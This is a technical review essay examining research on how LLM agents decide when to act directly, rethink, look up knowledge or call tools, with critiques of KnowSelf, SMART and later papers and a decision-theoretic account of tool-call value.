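On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B solved 82% of the problems without tools and had an overuse rate of 66%, so it called a tool on about four fifths of the problems it could solve alone. Qian and colleagues also gave XAgent and AgentGPT, two agent programs built on GPT models, 50 problems that GPT-4o can solve unaided and told them to use tools only if necessary. Both used tools anyway and took about ten times as long as the model alone. In one case AgentGPT called a code-writing tool after it had produced the answer.

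Their remedy was a training set, SMART-ER, in which every question needs both knowledge and tools. It covers three domains:

- Maths questions combine simple arithmetic with harder calculations, for which the model can run code.
- Time questions combine stable facts with changing ones, for which it can search the web. For example, a model can recall which company Tim Cook runs but should look up that company's newest chip.
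- Intention questions are vague requests that leave out two to four details, and the model can ask the user for them.

The paper gives the size of the dataset as more than 3,000 questions, though its breakdown lists 4,955 for training and 600 for testing.

GPT-4o wrote most of the training material. It broke each question into steps and used the known solutions to label each step as answerable from knowledge or in need of a tool. Qian and colleagues discarded any question whose steps were all of one kind. GPT-4o then worked through the steps by reasoning or calling tools, and added a sentence to each explaining why the model's knowledge was enough or why it needed a tool. Tools were needed in 13% of the maths steps, 20% of the time steps and 45% of the intention steps. People checked 5% of the material at each stage and approved over 95% of that sample.

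Qian and colleagues split each training solution at its tool calls. The model was given the question and the solution so far, including the results of earlier calls, and learned to write the steps up to the next call or the final answer. They fine-tuned five Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters this way and named the resulting models SMARTAgent.

The paper's main result is 24% fewer tool calls and 37% better performance. Both figures are averages, and the results differ greatly between domains. The table shows averages across the five models. It compares each model's tool calls with those it made before training, and its score with that of the best alternative for that model.

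| Domain | Change in tool calls | Relative change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | −65% | +7% |
| Time | −40% | +16% |
| Intention | +33% | +26% to +79% on three measures |

The trained models correctly called more tools on the intention questions. The 12-billion-parameter Mistral made only 1.8 calls per vague request before training, too few to recover all the missing details, and 3.3 afterwards. SMART therefore corrected underuse as well as overuse, and most of the 37% gain comes from asking the user, played by a GPT model, more questions. The gains in maths were small and uneven. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral improved from 17% to 23%, while the 24-billion-parameter one fell from 76% to 70%.

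On the maths test, Llama-3.1-8B's calls per problem fell from 1.93 to 0.88, but its overuse rate barely changed, from 35.6% to 35.2%. It had mostly stopped making repeated calls on the same problem, and still used a tool on many problems it could solve without one. On GSM8K, which was not part of the training, its overuse rate fell from 66% to 38% with no loss of accuracy. On MINTQA, which was also not part of the training and mixes old and new facts, calls per question fell from 4.03 to 1.06 and accuracy rose from 16% to 30%.

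GPT-4o decided which steps in SMART need a tool, which weakens SMART as a test of self-awareness. The 7B and 70B models learned from the same labels, although the larger one can surely do more without help. Cheng and colleagues had already found that training a model on which questions another model could answer made it decline many that it could answer itself. SMARTAgent may have learned which kinds of step usually need a tool, such as anything about recent events, without learning much about its own limits. Qian and colleagues checked the models' confidence on 50 decisions between reasoning, searching and asking the user, and found it higher when the decision was correct, but "correct" again meant matching the dataset's labels. The results on unfamiliar tests show that such general rules are useful. A test of self-knowledge would have to use steps that one model can do and another can't.

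### Agents that receive knowledge at every step

Qiao and colleagues direct their "flood irrigation" criticism partly at KnowAgent, which Zhu, Qiao and colleagues introduced in 2024. In KnowAgent, people write symbolic knowledge about the available actions, which constrains what the agent does. For example, a rule might require the household agent to pick up a potato before heating it. The agent then improves by training on its own attempts. The design is the same whether or not the agent would have made a mistake without the rules.

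Two other systems in the comparison, ExpeL and WKM, work similarly. ExpeL puts lessons from past attempts into the agent's prompt, along with the most similar past attempts as examples. WKM uses a separately trained model to give advice on the whole task at the start and on the current situation at every step. By Qiao and colleagues' count, all three systems supply knowledge for 100% of actions, while KnowSelf does so for 15% to 26%. Qiao also worked on KnowAgent and WKM, so the criticism applies to the group's own earlier systems.

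Constant help has the advantage that the agent cannot wrongly decide to go without it. A selective agent saves money only if its monitoring is good enough, and only some of the six designs monitor the agent at all.

| System | What it monitors | What the agent does with the result | Does it judge its own ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-SAP | The scene and the quality of the plan | Revises the plan | No |
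| Proactive Agent | The user and the computer | Offers help or stays silent | No |
| SAUP | The model's uncertainty and how well observations fit | Nothing | Yes, but only after the attempt |
| Self-DC | Confidence in an answer | Recalls, splits the question or searches | Yes |
| SMART | Whether a step needs a tool | Reasons, runs code, searches or asks the user | Partly, using GPT-4o's labels |
| KnowAgent | Nothing | Follows the same action rules throughout | No |

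### Were Qiao and colleagues the first to pose the problem?

Qiao and colleagues write in KnowSelf that, to the best of their knowledge, they are the first to propose the problem of agentic self-awareness, but earlier papers make this hard to defend as a claim about the general problem. SMART, by Qian and colleagues, came out two months earlier with "Self-Aware Agent" in its title, and its central question was "when should the agent rely on external tools versus its own knowledge?" Self-DC, which Wang and colleagues first posted in February 2024, fourteen months before KnowSelf, already used a model's confidence to control what the model did next. SMART also cites SMARTCAL, a 2024 paper by Shen, Zhu and Chen on "self-aware tool-use".

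A narrower claim is more plausible. In Self-DC and SMART, the model gathers information to answer a question or clarify a request, and searching does not change the facts it is looking for. Qiao and colleagues' household agent changes the kitchen with every move and may have to deal with the consequences. They also made rethinking a separate option, in addition to acting at once and looking something up, and labelled each situation by whether the agent being trained got the action right on its first or second try. None of the five earlier systems combines these features.

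## How does KnowSelf teach an agent to act, rethink or look something up?

KnowSelf starts from expert trajectories and a model with no training on the task. At each step, the model proposes an action, and if its action differs from the expert's, it gets a second try. Qiao and colleagues label the step according to the result of these attempts, then fine-tune the model on the labelled steps. The trained agent writes a Reflection token when it should rethink an action and a Knowledge token when it should look something up. Both tokens are added to the model's vocabulary, and the program that runs the agent responds when one appears.

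### Labelling a step

The model sees the expert's history $h_t$ but not the expert's next action, $a_{t+1}$. If $a^p_{t+1}$ is the model's first proposal and $a^r_{t+1}$ is its second, the rule is

$$\text{label} = \begin{cases} \text{fast thinking} & \text{if } a^p_{t+1} = a_{t+1} \\ \text{slow thinking} & \text{if } a^p_{t+1} \ne a_{t+1} \text{ and } a^r_{t+1} = a_{t+1} \\ \text{knowledgeable thinking} & \text{if neither equals } a_{t+1} \end{cases}$$

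Suppose the agent is standing at the microwave with a potato, and the expert's next command is "heat potato 1 with microwave 1". This step can get any of the three labels, depending on what the model proposes:

| Label | First proposal | Second proposal | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast thinking | heat potato 1 with microwave 1 | None needed | The heating command |
| Slow thinking | open microwave 1 | heat potato 1 with microwave 1 | Its first proposal, the Reflection token, its reasoning on the second try, and the heating command |
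| Knowledgeable thinking | put potato 1 in/on microwave 1 | open microwave 1 | The Knowledge token, a relevant rule, and the heating command |

When the agent generates the Reflection token, it has already proposed an action that it can check. The Knowledge token comes before any action, so the agent has to predict that it would fail even with a second try.

GPT-4o wrote the rules by comparing its own wrong actions with the expert's. It used 36 such pairs from ALFWorld, six for each type of task, and 20 from WebShop, the simulated online shop. Each rule describes a situation and what the agent should do in it. After merging, at most 24 rules remain for ALFWorld and 10 for WebShop, and producing them cost less than $7 in total. For each step that needs knowledge, another large model, DeepSeek-V3, picks the most suitable rule. When it prepares the training data, DeepSeek-V3 sees both the model's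 wrong action and the right one.

### Problems with the labels

The rule can mislabel a step because it counts only the expert's action as correct. If the expert looks for a potato in cabinet 3 and the model proposes cabinet 5 and then cabinet 7, the step gets the label for knowledgeable thinking, even if both guesses were sensible. The agent couldn't work out from general search advice which cabinet the expert opened, so such labels train it to ask for help it doesn't need. Even in the microwave example, opening the door first might be harmless.

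The second try is also easier than rethinking at run time, when the trained agent has to notice a mistake by itself. The prompt for the second try tells the model that something is wrong with its action and that it should choose another. A slow-thinking label therefore shows that the model can correct a mistake once the prompt has pointed it out.

Another weakness is that the labels describe the model as it was before training. Llama-3.1-8B completes 28% of ALFWorld tasks with simple prompting and 84% after KnowSelf training, so it must have learned to handle many steps that it once got wrong. The labels don't change during training, so the agent may keep learning to ask about steps it has already mastered.

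The model only proposes one action at a time from the expert's history, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes, even though Qiao and colleagues call the labelled trajectories "self-explored". An agent most needs to judge what it can do after a mistake, such as picking up a tomato instead of a potato, but the expert's trajectories are unlikely to contain such situations.

### Two stages of training

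The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the labelled outputs. With $y$ for the output and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{self}}$ for the set of labelled steps, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(h_t,\,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{self}}} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid h_t)$$

The loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the target output after each history, so it falls as the model gives these outputs higher probability. As written, the formula covers the whole output, which for slow-thinking steps includes the original mistake. The model therefore learns to make the mistake as well as to correct it.

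For the second stage, Qiao and colleagues run the fine-tuned model on the training steps again and collect the outputs $y^p$ that contain a wrong action. They pair each of these with the right output $y$ for the same step. The model then learns to prefer the right output, using a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid h_t)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^p \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^p \mid h_t)}\right)$$

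Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the model from the end of the first stage, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant set to 0.5. The first fraction measures how much more likely the right output has become since the first stage, and the second does the same for the wrong output. The loss falls as the first fraction grows relative to the second. At the start both fractions are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the right output becomes twice as likely and the wrong one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.41.

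The trouble is that only the gap counts. If the right output becomes half as likely and the wrong one an eighth as likely, the loss also falls to 0.41, although the model has become worse at producing the right output. Qiao and colleagues therefore add a second term that rewards the right output directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid h_t)}{|y|}$$

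The added term is the supervised loss again, divided by the output length $|y|$ and weighted by $\alpha = 1$. Training failed to converge without the division by length.

The extra term made a large difference to Llama-3.1-8B on ALFWorld:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | 79.85 |
| Supervised stage, then DPO | 75.37 |
| Second stage only, with the combined loss | 74.63 |
| Supervised stage, then the combined loss | 84.33 |

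Preference training without the extra term left the agent worse than no preference training. Qiao and colleagues write that they settled on the combined loss "after repeated attempts". They list only training and test tasks, with no validation set, so if they compared the losses on the test tasks, the final score is somewhat inflated.

### What happens at run time

At each step, the trained agent can do one of three things. If it writes only an action, the program carries it out. If it writes an action followed by the Reflection token, it then reasons about the action, and the program carries out the revised version. If it starts with the Knowledge token, the program requests a rule from DeepSeek-V3 and adds it to the agent's context before the agent writes its action.

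DeepSeek-V3 no longer sees the right action, so it has to choose a rule from the task and the history alone. The agent learned from rules chosen with the right action known, and the rules it gets now may fit less well. The choice of rules affects the agent's score on ALFWorld, which rose from 84.33 to 85.82 when GPT-4o chose them and to 87.31 when a small text-matching model trained for the purpose did. Qiao and colleagues kept DeepSeek-V3 because it was cheaper than GPT-4o and, unlike the small model, needed no retraining for new types of task.

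The agent therefore decides when it needs help, while a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, decides what help to give. DeepSeek-V3's prompt also contains advice that people wrote. For household tasks, it lists the typical stages of each type, such as having taken an object and needing to find somewhere to heat it. For shopping tasks, it tells DeepSeek-V3 to make sure the agent clicks on every option, such as colour and size. Some of the success on steps where the agent gets help is due to DeepSeek-V3 and its prompt.

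### Results on ALFWorld and WebShop

Qiao and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, on 2,851 expert trajectories from ALFWorld and 1,598 from WebShop. ALFWorld scores a completed task as 1 and anything else as 0, while WebShop gives partial credit for a purchase that meets some of the requirements. Besides ExpeL, KnowAgent and WKM, they compared KnowSelf with three methods that supply no knowledge. ReAct prompts the model to alternate between thoughts and actions. Reflexion lets the model retry a whole task up to five times after written feedback and counts the best attempt. ETO trains on expert trajectories and then applies DPO to the agent's own failed attempts.

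The table gives average scores out of 100, with the share of steps that received knowledge in brackets for KnowSelf:

| Method | Knowledge | ALFWorld, Llama | ALFWorld, Gemma | WebShop, Llama | WebShop, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | None | 27.61 | 8.96 | – | – |
| Reflexion | None | 51.49 | 17.16 | 60.60 | 21.63 |
| ExpeL | Every step | 41.04 | 4.48 | 49.58 | 16.05 |
| ETO | None | 78.36 | 71.64 | 63.93 | 61.78 |
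| KnowAgent | Every step | 75.37 | 73.88 | 61.82 | 60.05 |
| WKM | Every step | 77.61 | 76.12 | – | – |
| KnowSelf | Some steps | 84.33 (15.01%) | 79.85 (26.41%) | 67.14 (17.12%) | 63.65 (21.73%) |

KnowSelf has the best score in every column, but its margins are small. On ALFWorld's 134 test tasks, KnowSelf completed 113 with Llama, compared with 105 for ETO and 104 for WKM. Five tasks of its eight-task lead over ETO come from one category, cooling an object, where KnowSelf completed 18 of 21 and ETO 13. If the two methods were equally good and their results independent, a gap of at least eight tasks in either direction would still occur about one time in five. A task-by-task comparison would be more informative, but Qiao and colleagues report only totals. With Gemma, KnowSelf leads WKM by five tasks. The best evidence for a real advantage is that KnowSelf scored highest with both models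 in both environments.

For the small models, the Reflexion baseline's scores by task type don't fit the published task counts. For example, Llama scored 22.73% on cleaning tasks, but no whole number of successes on the 31 cleaning tasks gives that percentage. Reflexion may have run on a different mix of tasks.

On ALFWorld, Gemma with KnowSelf beat GPT-4o with ReAct, which scored 76.12, and Llama with KnowSelf came close to GPT-4o with Reflexion, which scored 85.07. These results are weak evidence about self-awareness, because GPT-4o had only two worked examples, while the small models had thousands of expert trajectories. Llama trained with ETO instead of KnowSelf also beat GPT-4o with ReAct.

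Using knowledge at 15% of steps takes far fewer calls to the helper than using it at every step. But the percentage leaves out rethinking, which also takes computation. It also doesn't show whether the agent asks at the right moments. To judge that, we would need to know how often the Knowledge token falls on a step that the trained agent would otherwise get wrong, and how often the agent gets a step wrong without asking, but Qiao and colleagues report neither figure.

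### Removing parts of the method

Qiao and colleagues also ran KnowSelf without reflection, without knowledge, and without either. With neither, the agent simply imitates the expert, and it did worse than with both. For both models, reflection alone worked better than knowledge alone. They conclude that agents often could find the correct action but fall into habits. This fits how they labeled the steps, since a slow-thinking step is by definition one that the model can get right by itself.

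Supplying knowledge at every step did worse than letting the agent choose when to get it. For Gemma, it did worse even than selective knowledge without any reflection. This is the paper's best evidence that too much help can harm a weak model. But it doesn't show that the agent chooses the right steps, because less knowledge might work better no matter which steps receive it. Supplying knowledge at the same rate but at random steps would separate the two explanations, and Qiao and colleagues did not run that test.

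### Unfamiliar tasks

To test whether the ability carries over to new types of task, Qiao and colleagues trained agents on three simpler types of household task: putting an object somewhere, cleaning one, and examining one under a lamp. They then tested the agents on heating an object, cooling one, and putting away two. ETO completed one of the 17 two-object tasks (5.88%) and none of the others. KnowAgent completed none. KnowSelf did better than Reflexion on all three new types.

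ETO and KnowAgent collapsed even though untrained Llama with ReAct completes 57% of the cooling tasks, so training on a narrow set of tasks seems to have destroyed an ability the model already had. KnowSelf avoided this, but it is less clear that self-awareness was the reason. The usual knowledge base draws on all six types of task, and the prompt for DeepSeek-V3 describes the stages of heating and cooling. Unless Qiao and colleagues removed this material, which they don't mention doing, KnowSelf could look up how to do the tasks it had not trained on. But access to knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because KnowAgent also has rules about actions and still failed.

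### Is there a threshold in the training data?

When Qiao and colleagues trained on random subsets of the labelled steps, scores rose steadily with the size of the subset. In a second experiment, they kept the total amount of data fixed by filling the rest with ordinary expert steps. Scores for both models then fluctuated or fell until labelled steps made up 40% of the data. They speculate that self-awareness might emerge only above this share.

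A simpler explanation is that ordinary expert steps show the right action with no token, whether or not the model could have found that action by itself. When few steps are labelled, most of the difficult steps therefore teach the model to act at once, and a minority teach it to stop and ask. This conflict would weaken as the share of labelled steps grew, without any sudden change in what the model can do. With 134 test tasks, we should also expect some fluctuation by chance. The 40% figure is a reason to avoid diluting this kind of data, but weak evidence of a general threshold.

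### Where in the network does the decision appear?

A language model processes text through a series of layers, and normally only the last one produces a word. Qiao and colleagues attached a copy of the output stage to every layer to see which word each would produce at the start of a step. They compared histories where the agent acts directly with histories where it asks for knowledge. In both Llama and Gemma, the Knowledge token and the word that begins a direct answer became likely only in the last few layers. When the agent was about to ask for knowledge, the word that begins a direct answer was sometimes briefly more likely than the Knowledge token.

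The experiment shows that the choice of word becomes readable in these final layers, but not that the agent decides only there whether it needs knowledge, as Qiao and colleagues conclude. Earlier layers could already represent that the step is difficult, in a form that the output stage can't translate into a word. A probe trained separately on each layer could check this. The experiment also provides no evidence about reflection. The Reflection token stayed at zero, which they attribute to the sample having no slow-thinking steps, but that token comes after a proposed action and so would hardly ever be the first word anyway.

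### Can prompting do the same?

Qiao and colleagues also tried describing the two tokens in a prompt, without training the models. Llama then scored 42.54 on ALFWorld, about half its score with training. It solved two more tasks than with ExpeL, but far fewer than with Reflexion. Gemma scored 6.72, slightly worse than with ReAct. Small models evidently have trouble following such instructions.

Qiao and colleagues make a much broader claim in the heading of their next experiment, that "state-of-the-art reasoning models fall short" at this ability through prompting alone. Their evidence is one example each from OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. o1 asks for knowledge and still chooses a wrong action, where KnowSelf only needs to rethink. R1 relies on its own reasoning and stays wrong after rethinking, where KnowSelf asks for knowledge. They give no scores for either model, so the examples don't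 show how often these two kinds of mistake occur.

### Later tests of selective help

A year later, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the missing test with random steps while working on a closely related question. *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* studied agents that store lessons from past attempts. Its method, ExpWeaver, only adds a prompt instruction that lets the agent consult its stored experience while it reasons, by writing a retrieval token. The researchers compared this with consulting experience at every step, only at the start, or never, using seven models and four existing memory systems. ExpWeaver did best in nearly all settings.

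For two of the models, they also supplied experience at random steps, at the same average rate as the agent's own requests. In another version, the agent chose its moments as usual but got nothing back. The success rates on ALFWorld, for two of the memory systems, were as follows:

| Model and memory system | Agent chooses | Random steps | Agent chooses, gets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, ReasoningBank | 73.37 | 68.46 | 71.64 |
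| Qwen3-32B, G-Memory | 83.33 | 71.64 | 75.37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReasoningBank | 91.79 | 84.33 | 86.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, G-Memory | 88.81 | 81.34 | 85.82 |

The agent's own choice of steps was also best in the eight other comparisons, on WebShop and HotpotQA. In ten of the twelve comparisons, giving the agent experience at random steps worked worse than giving it none at the steps it chose. Badly timed help seems to distract these models, much as Qiao and colleagues suspected.

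But the agents may not need much self-awareness to choose well. On ALFWorld with ReasoningBank, they made most requests at the first step and a few later, often after repeatedly failing to find an object. A similar fixed schedule might do nearly as well, and comparing the agents with it would be a harder test than comparing them with random steps. Strong models made almost no requests. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.00 per ALFWorld task with both memory systems in the table, so any advantage it had over constant help came from working without help.

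ExpWeaver also weakens the broad claim about prompting. Models larger and newer than those Qiao and colleagues trained can make useful choices about when to ask if they are given a short instruction. The results don't show whether training would improve those choices further, or whether o1 and R1 could have done the same with a better prompt.

*ExpSeek* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a web agent guidance without waiting for it to ask. Guidance is triggered by high entropy, which means that the model is spreading its probability over many possible next words. The agent needs no training, but the entropy threshold has to be fitted to labelled steps. Entropy was a weak sign of a wrong step in the middle of an attempt (AUROC 0.62) and a better one at the final answer (0.72). Guidance still raised average accuracy on four web benchmarks by 9.3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 7.5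 for Qwen3-32B. For the 8B model, guiding only final answers added 6.8 points and guiding only earlier steps added 4.4, which is consistent with entropy being more reliable at the final answer. *Learning Situation-Conditioned Thinking Policies for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026) moves the decision to a separate small model, which learns what kind of thinking a situation requires, and leaves the reasoning to a large model.

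*Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses the name in a second sense, for judging whether a task can be done at all, regardless of the agent's own ability.

### Learning the choice from outcomes

Several groups have tried to avoid the weaknesses of expert labels by letting the agent learn from the results of its own actions. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) also compares the expert's action with alternatives the agent proposes, but it carries out the alternatives and trains the agent on the results. The agent can then find out whether cabinet 5 is as good a place to look as cabinet 3.

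Reinforcement learning rewards success directly. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the agent attempts the same task several times and learns to favour what it did in the better attempts. Zhao, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way on ALFWorld. The version that chose when to consult its experience scored 5.3 percentage points higher than one given that experience only at the start, and 8.0 points higher than one given it at every step. So an agent can improve with selective help even when nobody labels the steps where it should ask.

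Success or failure at the end still doesn't show which request for help made the difference. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Only When Needed*, deal with this by running the attempt twice from the point where the agent asks. One continuation, $i$, includes the retrieved experience, and the other, $j$, starts from the same history without it. The comparison is

$$\Delta_i = (R_i - R_j) + \lambda\,\frac{T_j - T_i}{\max(T_j, 1)}$$

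Here $R$ is the reward that each continuation earns from the environment, $T$ is its number of steps, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to speed. Asking for help earns the agent a bonus when $\Delta_i$ is positive and an equal penalty when it is negative. Suppose the agent heats the potato and puts it on the countertop both with and without help, but takes 12 steps with help and 16 without. The rewards cancel, and the agent earns the bonus because help saved a quarter of the steps.

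This method doesn't need a single right action, because any route to the goal counts. It also measures what the agent needs at its current stage of training, whereas KnowSelf's labels date from before training. On ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B completed 71.28% of tasks with the full system, compared with 67.69% for ordinary GRPO, and took 12.7 rounds per task instead of 17.8. On ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, the figures were 73.5% and 52.0%. The full system also keeps learning and adding to its memory during the test, so better timing accounts for only part of the gain. These scores can't be compared with KnowSelf's 84.33%, because the model and setup are different.

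Comparing two continuations also has weaknesses. Either one may succeed or fail by luck. And because the second continuation is generated only when the agent asks for help, the bonus gives no direct feedback about moments when the agent should have asked but didn't.

In *Think Fast and Slow*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to teach an agent when to act at once and when to think longer. Their agent, CogRouter, has four levels of thinking, from an instant response to imagining the consequences of several actions. It does not use outside knowledge. After each successful attempt, training rewrites the reasoning for every step at all four levels while keeping the action the same. It then gives more credit to the levels at which the model gave that action the highest probability. Under ordinary GRPO, which lacks this comparison, Qwen2.5-7B drifted towards the deepest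 level and ended up using it for 77% of its ALFWorld steps. CogRouter used it for 12% and responded instantly on 55%.

With Llama-3.1-8B, CogRouter completed 91.5% of 200 ALFWorld tasks and wrote about 810 tokens per task, compared with 84.0% and about 3,940 for GRPO. Qiao and colleagues tested KnowSelf on a different set of 134 tasks, so these results don't show that CogRouter beats KnowSelf.

Yang and colleagues also report that supervised training alone did not teach the agent to adapt, because the agent copied GPT-4o's preferences for certain levels. That criticism applies only partly to KnowSelf, whose labels depend on the mistakes of the model being trained. But those labels are also fixed, so training on them can't correct an agent that begins to rethink too often. CogRouter can correct that habit, but it has nothing to look up. Cai and colleagues trained an agent that learns when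 to look something up, but it has no separate option to rethink.

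## When is it worth calling a tool, and do agents judge this well?

Teaching an agent when to ask for help requires a standard for when it should. According to decision theory, an agent should call a tool if the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks. This standard applies to any tool, whether a search engine, a calculator or a manual.

### The decision rule

Let $p_0$ be the agent's chance of completing the task without the tool and $p_1$ its chance with the tool. Let $V$ be how much better success is than failure, and $c$ the cost of the call in money, time and computation. Going on alone is worth $p_0V$ on average, and calling is worth $p_1V - c$. Calling is therefore better when

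$$(p_1 - p_0)\,V > c$$

Suppose success is worth 10, the agent succeeds 80% of the time alone and 95% of the time with the tool, and a call costs 1. The call raises the chance of success by 0.15, which is worth 1.5, so the agent should make it. On average it ends up with 8.5 instead of 8. If success were worth only 5, the same rise would be worth 0.75, which is less than the call costs, so the agent should work alone.

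*ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that answer questions about images, calls the rise $p_1 - p_0$ the value of information and credits the idea to Howard (1966). A search that can't change what the agent does later has no such value, even if the result is interesting. The chances in the rule refer to the whole task, so a call that helps only ten steps later still counts.

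The rule can also be written as a confidence threshold. The agent should call the tool when $p_0 < p_1 - c/V$, which in the example means when its chance of succeeding alone is below 0.85. The threshold falls if the tool is less reliable or more expensive, and rises with the stakes.

### What overconfidence costs

An agent has to use its own estimates of $p_0$ and $p_1$. Suppose it believes that it succeeds 90% of the time alone, when the true figure is 80%. It expects a benefit of only 0.5 from the call, so it doesn't make it and loses an average of 0.5 per task compared with calling. An underconfident agent that believes it succeeds 80% of the time, when the true figure is 90%, makes the opposite mistake and calls the tool even though the benefit of 0.5 is less than the cost of 1.

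Some errors in an agent's estimates don't change its decision. An agent that puts its chance of succeeding alone at 84% instead of 80% still makes the call, because 84% is below the threshold. An agent that overrates its chances with and without the tool by the same amount also decides correctly, since only the difference counts. High stakes make overconfidence less likely to change the decision but more harmful when it does. If success is worth 100, the agent skips the call only if it believes it succeeds at least 94% of the time alone, but skipping then lowers its expected value by 14.

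Some evidence suggests that agents make poor decisions mainly because their estimates are poor. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that when language models chose whether to accept contracts, their choices were roughly rational given their own stated chances of success. Better estimates should therefore lead to better decisions. But a tool-using agent has to estimate both whether a call is warranted and whether its final answer is right. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that an agent's confidence in each can be wrong in different directions, so correcting one estimate doesn't correct the other.

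### Should agents call tools only when they must?

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* for a stricter standard, under which an agent should use an external tool only when it can't reliably complete the task by reasoning from what it already has. In one of their examples, an agent that already knows whether Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas were both opera composers shouldn't search for the answer, even if the search would confirm it.

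Their "Theory of Agent" extends the knowledge boundary from questions to tasks. On one side are the tasks that a given model can complete reliably by reasoning alone, and on the other are those for which it needs outside information or has to change something in the world. The agent can't see the boundary directly, so it estimates its chance $p_{\text{int}}$ of succeeding by reasoning alone and compares this with a threshold $\alpha$:

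$$\text{next move} = \begin{cases} \text{keep reasoning} & \text{if } p_{\text{int}} \ge \alpha \\ \text{use an external tool} & \text{if } p_{\text{int}} < \alpha \end{cases}$$

Overestimating $p_{\text{int}}$ leads to hallucination and long, fruitless reasoning, while underestimating it leads to unnecessary tool calls. The estimate can rise during a task as the agent gathers information.

In the earlier example, an $\alpha$ of 0.85 would give the same decision as the rule from decision theory. The two standards lead to different decisions when the tool is poor or nearly free. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time alone and 15% with the tool, it should call the tool under a fixed threshold, even though the call costs 1 and brings a benefit of only 0.5. If a free tool would raise its chance of success from 97% to 99%, the call is worthwhile under decision theory, but Wang and colleagues would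 consider it unnecessary.

Their reasons for avoiding unnecessary calls go beyond cost. They argue that each task demands a minimum of "epistemic effort", $E^\star$, which the agent can divide between reasoning and tools but can't escape:

$$E_{\text{int}} + E_{\text{ext}} \ge E^\star$$

This is true by definition, because the paper defines $E^\star$ as the lowest total with which any strategy succeeds. This doesn't mean that reasoning and searching take equal effort. The paper also acknowledges that nobody can observe $E^\star$ directly.

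Wang and colleagues argue that an agent which always delegates a kind of task will never get better at it. They present this as a proposition, not an experimental result. It is plausible for a model that is still learning from its own attempts, but it gives a deployed model whose parameters no longer change no reason to delegate less. Developers could also give a model practice by withholding tools during training.

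### Need, benefit and budget

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, separate whether a model needs help from whether the tool provides it. They run the model on each task once without the tool and once with a compulsory call. The model needs help if its score without the tool falls below an acceptable level. The benefit, which they call utility, is the difference between the scores:

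$$\Delta^\star(x) = s^{\text{AT}}(x) - s^{\text{NT}}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $s^{\text{AT}}$ is the score with the tool and $s^{\text{NT}}$ is the score without it, both between 0 and 1. The tool can't help a model that already scores 1 without it, and may not help a model that scores lower. If the agent can make only $K$ calls, it should use them on the $K$ tasks with the largest positive benefits.

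Wu and colleagues tested seven models with a web search tool and a calculator. In one test, the models had to describe 500 entities taken from real chat logs. The table shows factual accuracy for five of the models and, in brackets, the share of tasks on which they searched. The last column gives the results of searching only where it turned out to help.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
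|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither distinguished between tasks. GPT-5.5 searched for about a third of the entities and scored no better than if it had never searched. The last column overstates how much better the models could do, because no agent can compare both results before choosing. GPT-5.5's answers also vary at random from run to run, so picking the better of two runs counts some luck as good judgement.

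The models made worse decisions when the number of tool calls was limited. They were poor at saving calls for the tasks where they would help most, and they often exceeded the limit. Wu and colleagues also tried to predict need and benefit from the models' internal activations. Need was much easier to predict because it depends only on the model and the task, while benefit also depends on the quality of the tool's output and how well the model uses it.

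### Calls that do harm

The decision rule allows $p_1$ to be lower than $p_0$, and this happens often. Searching improved GPT-OSS-120B's descriptions of 44% of the 350 entities for which it needed help, but worsened its descriptions of 32% of the 150 it already described well. On a set of maths problems with large numbers, Llama-3.2-3B did worst when it was free to call a calculator. It used the calculator on 97% of the problems and solved 2%. When Wu and colleagues kept its calls on only a fifth of the problems, it solved 14%.

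Liu and colleagues measured the effect of single tool calls within longer attempts. Their agent answered questions about images using tools such as text recognition and object detection, and they asked for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 calls. The call corrected a wrong answer in 11.8% of cases, spoiled a right one in 9.9%, and left the answer unchanged in 78.3%. On average, a call therefore raised the chance of a right answer by about 2 percentage points. If a right answer earns 10 points, such a call is worth making only if the penalty for making it is less than 0.19 points. This estimate may undervalue the calls, since some of them could help only at a later step.

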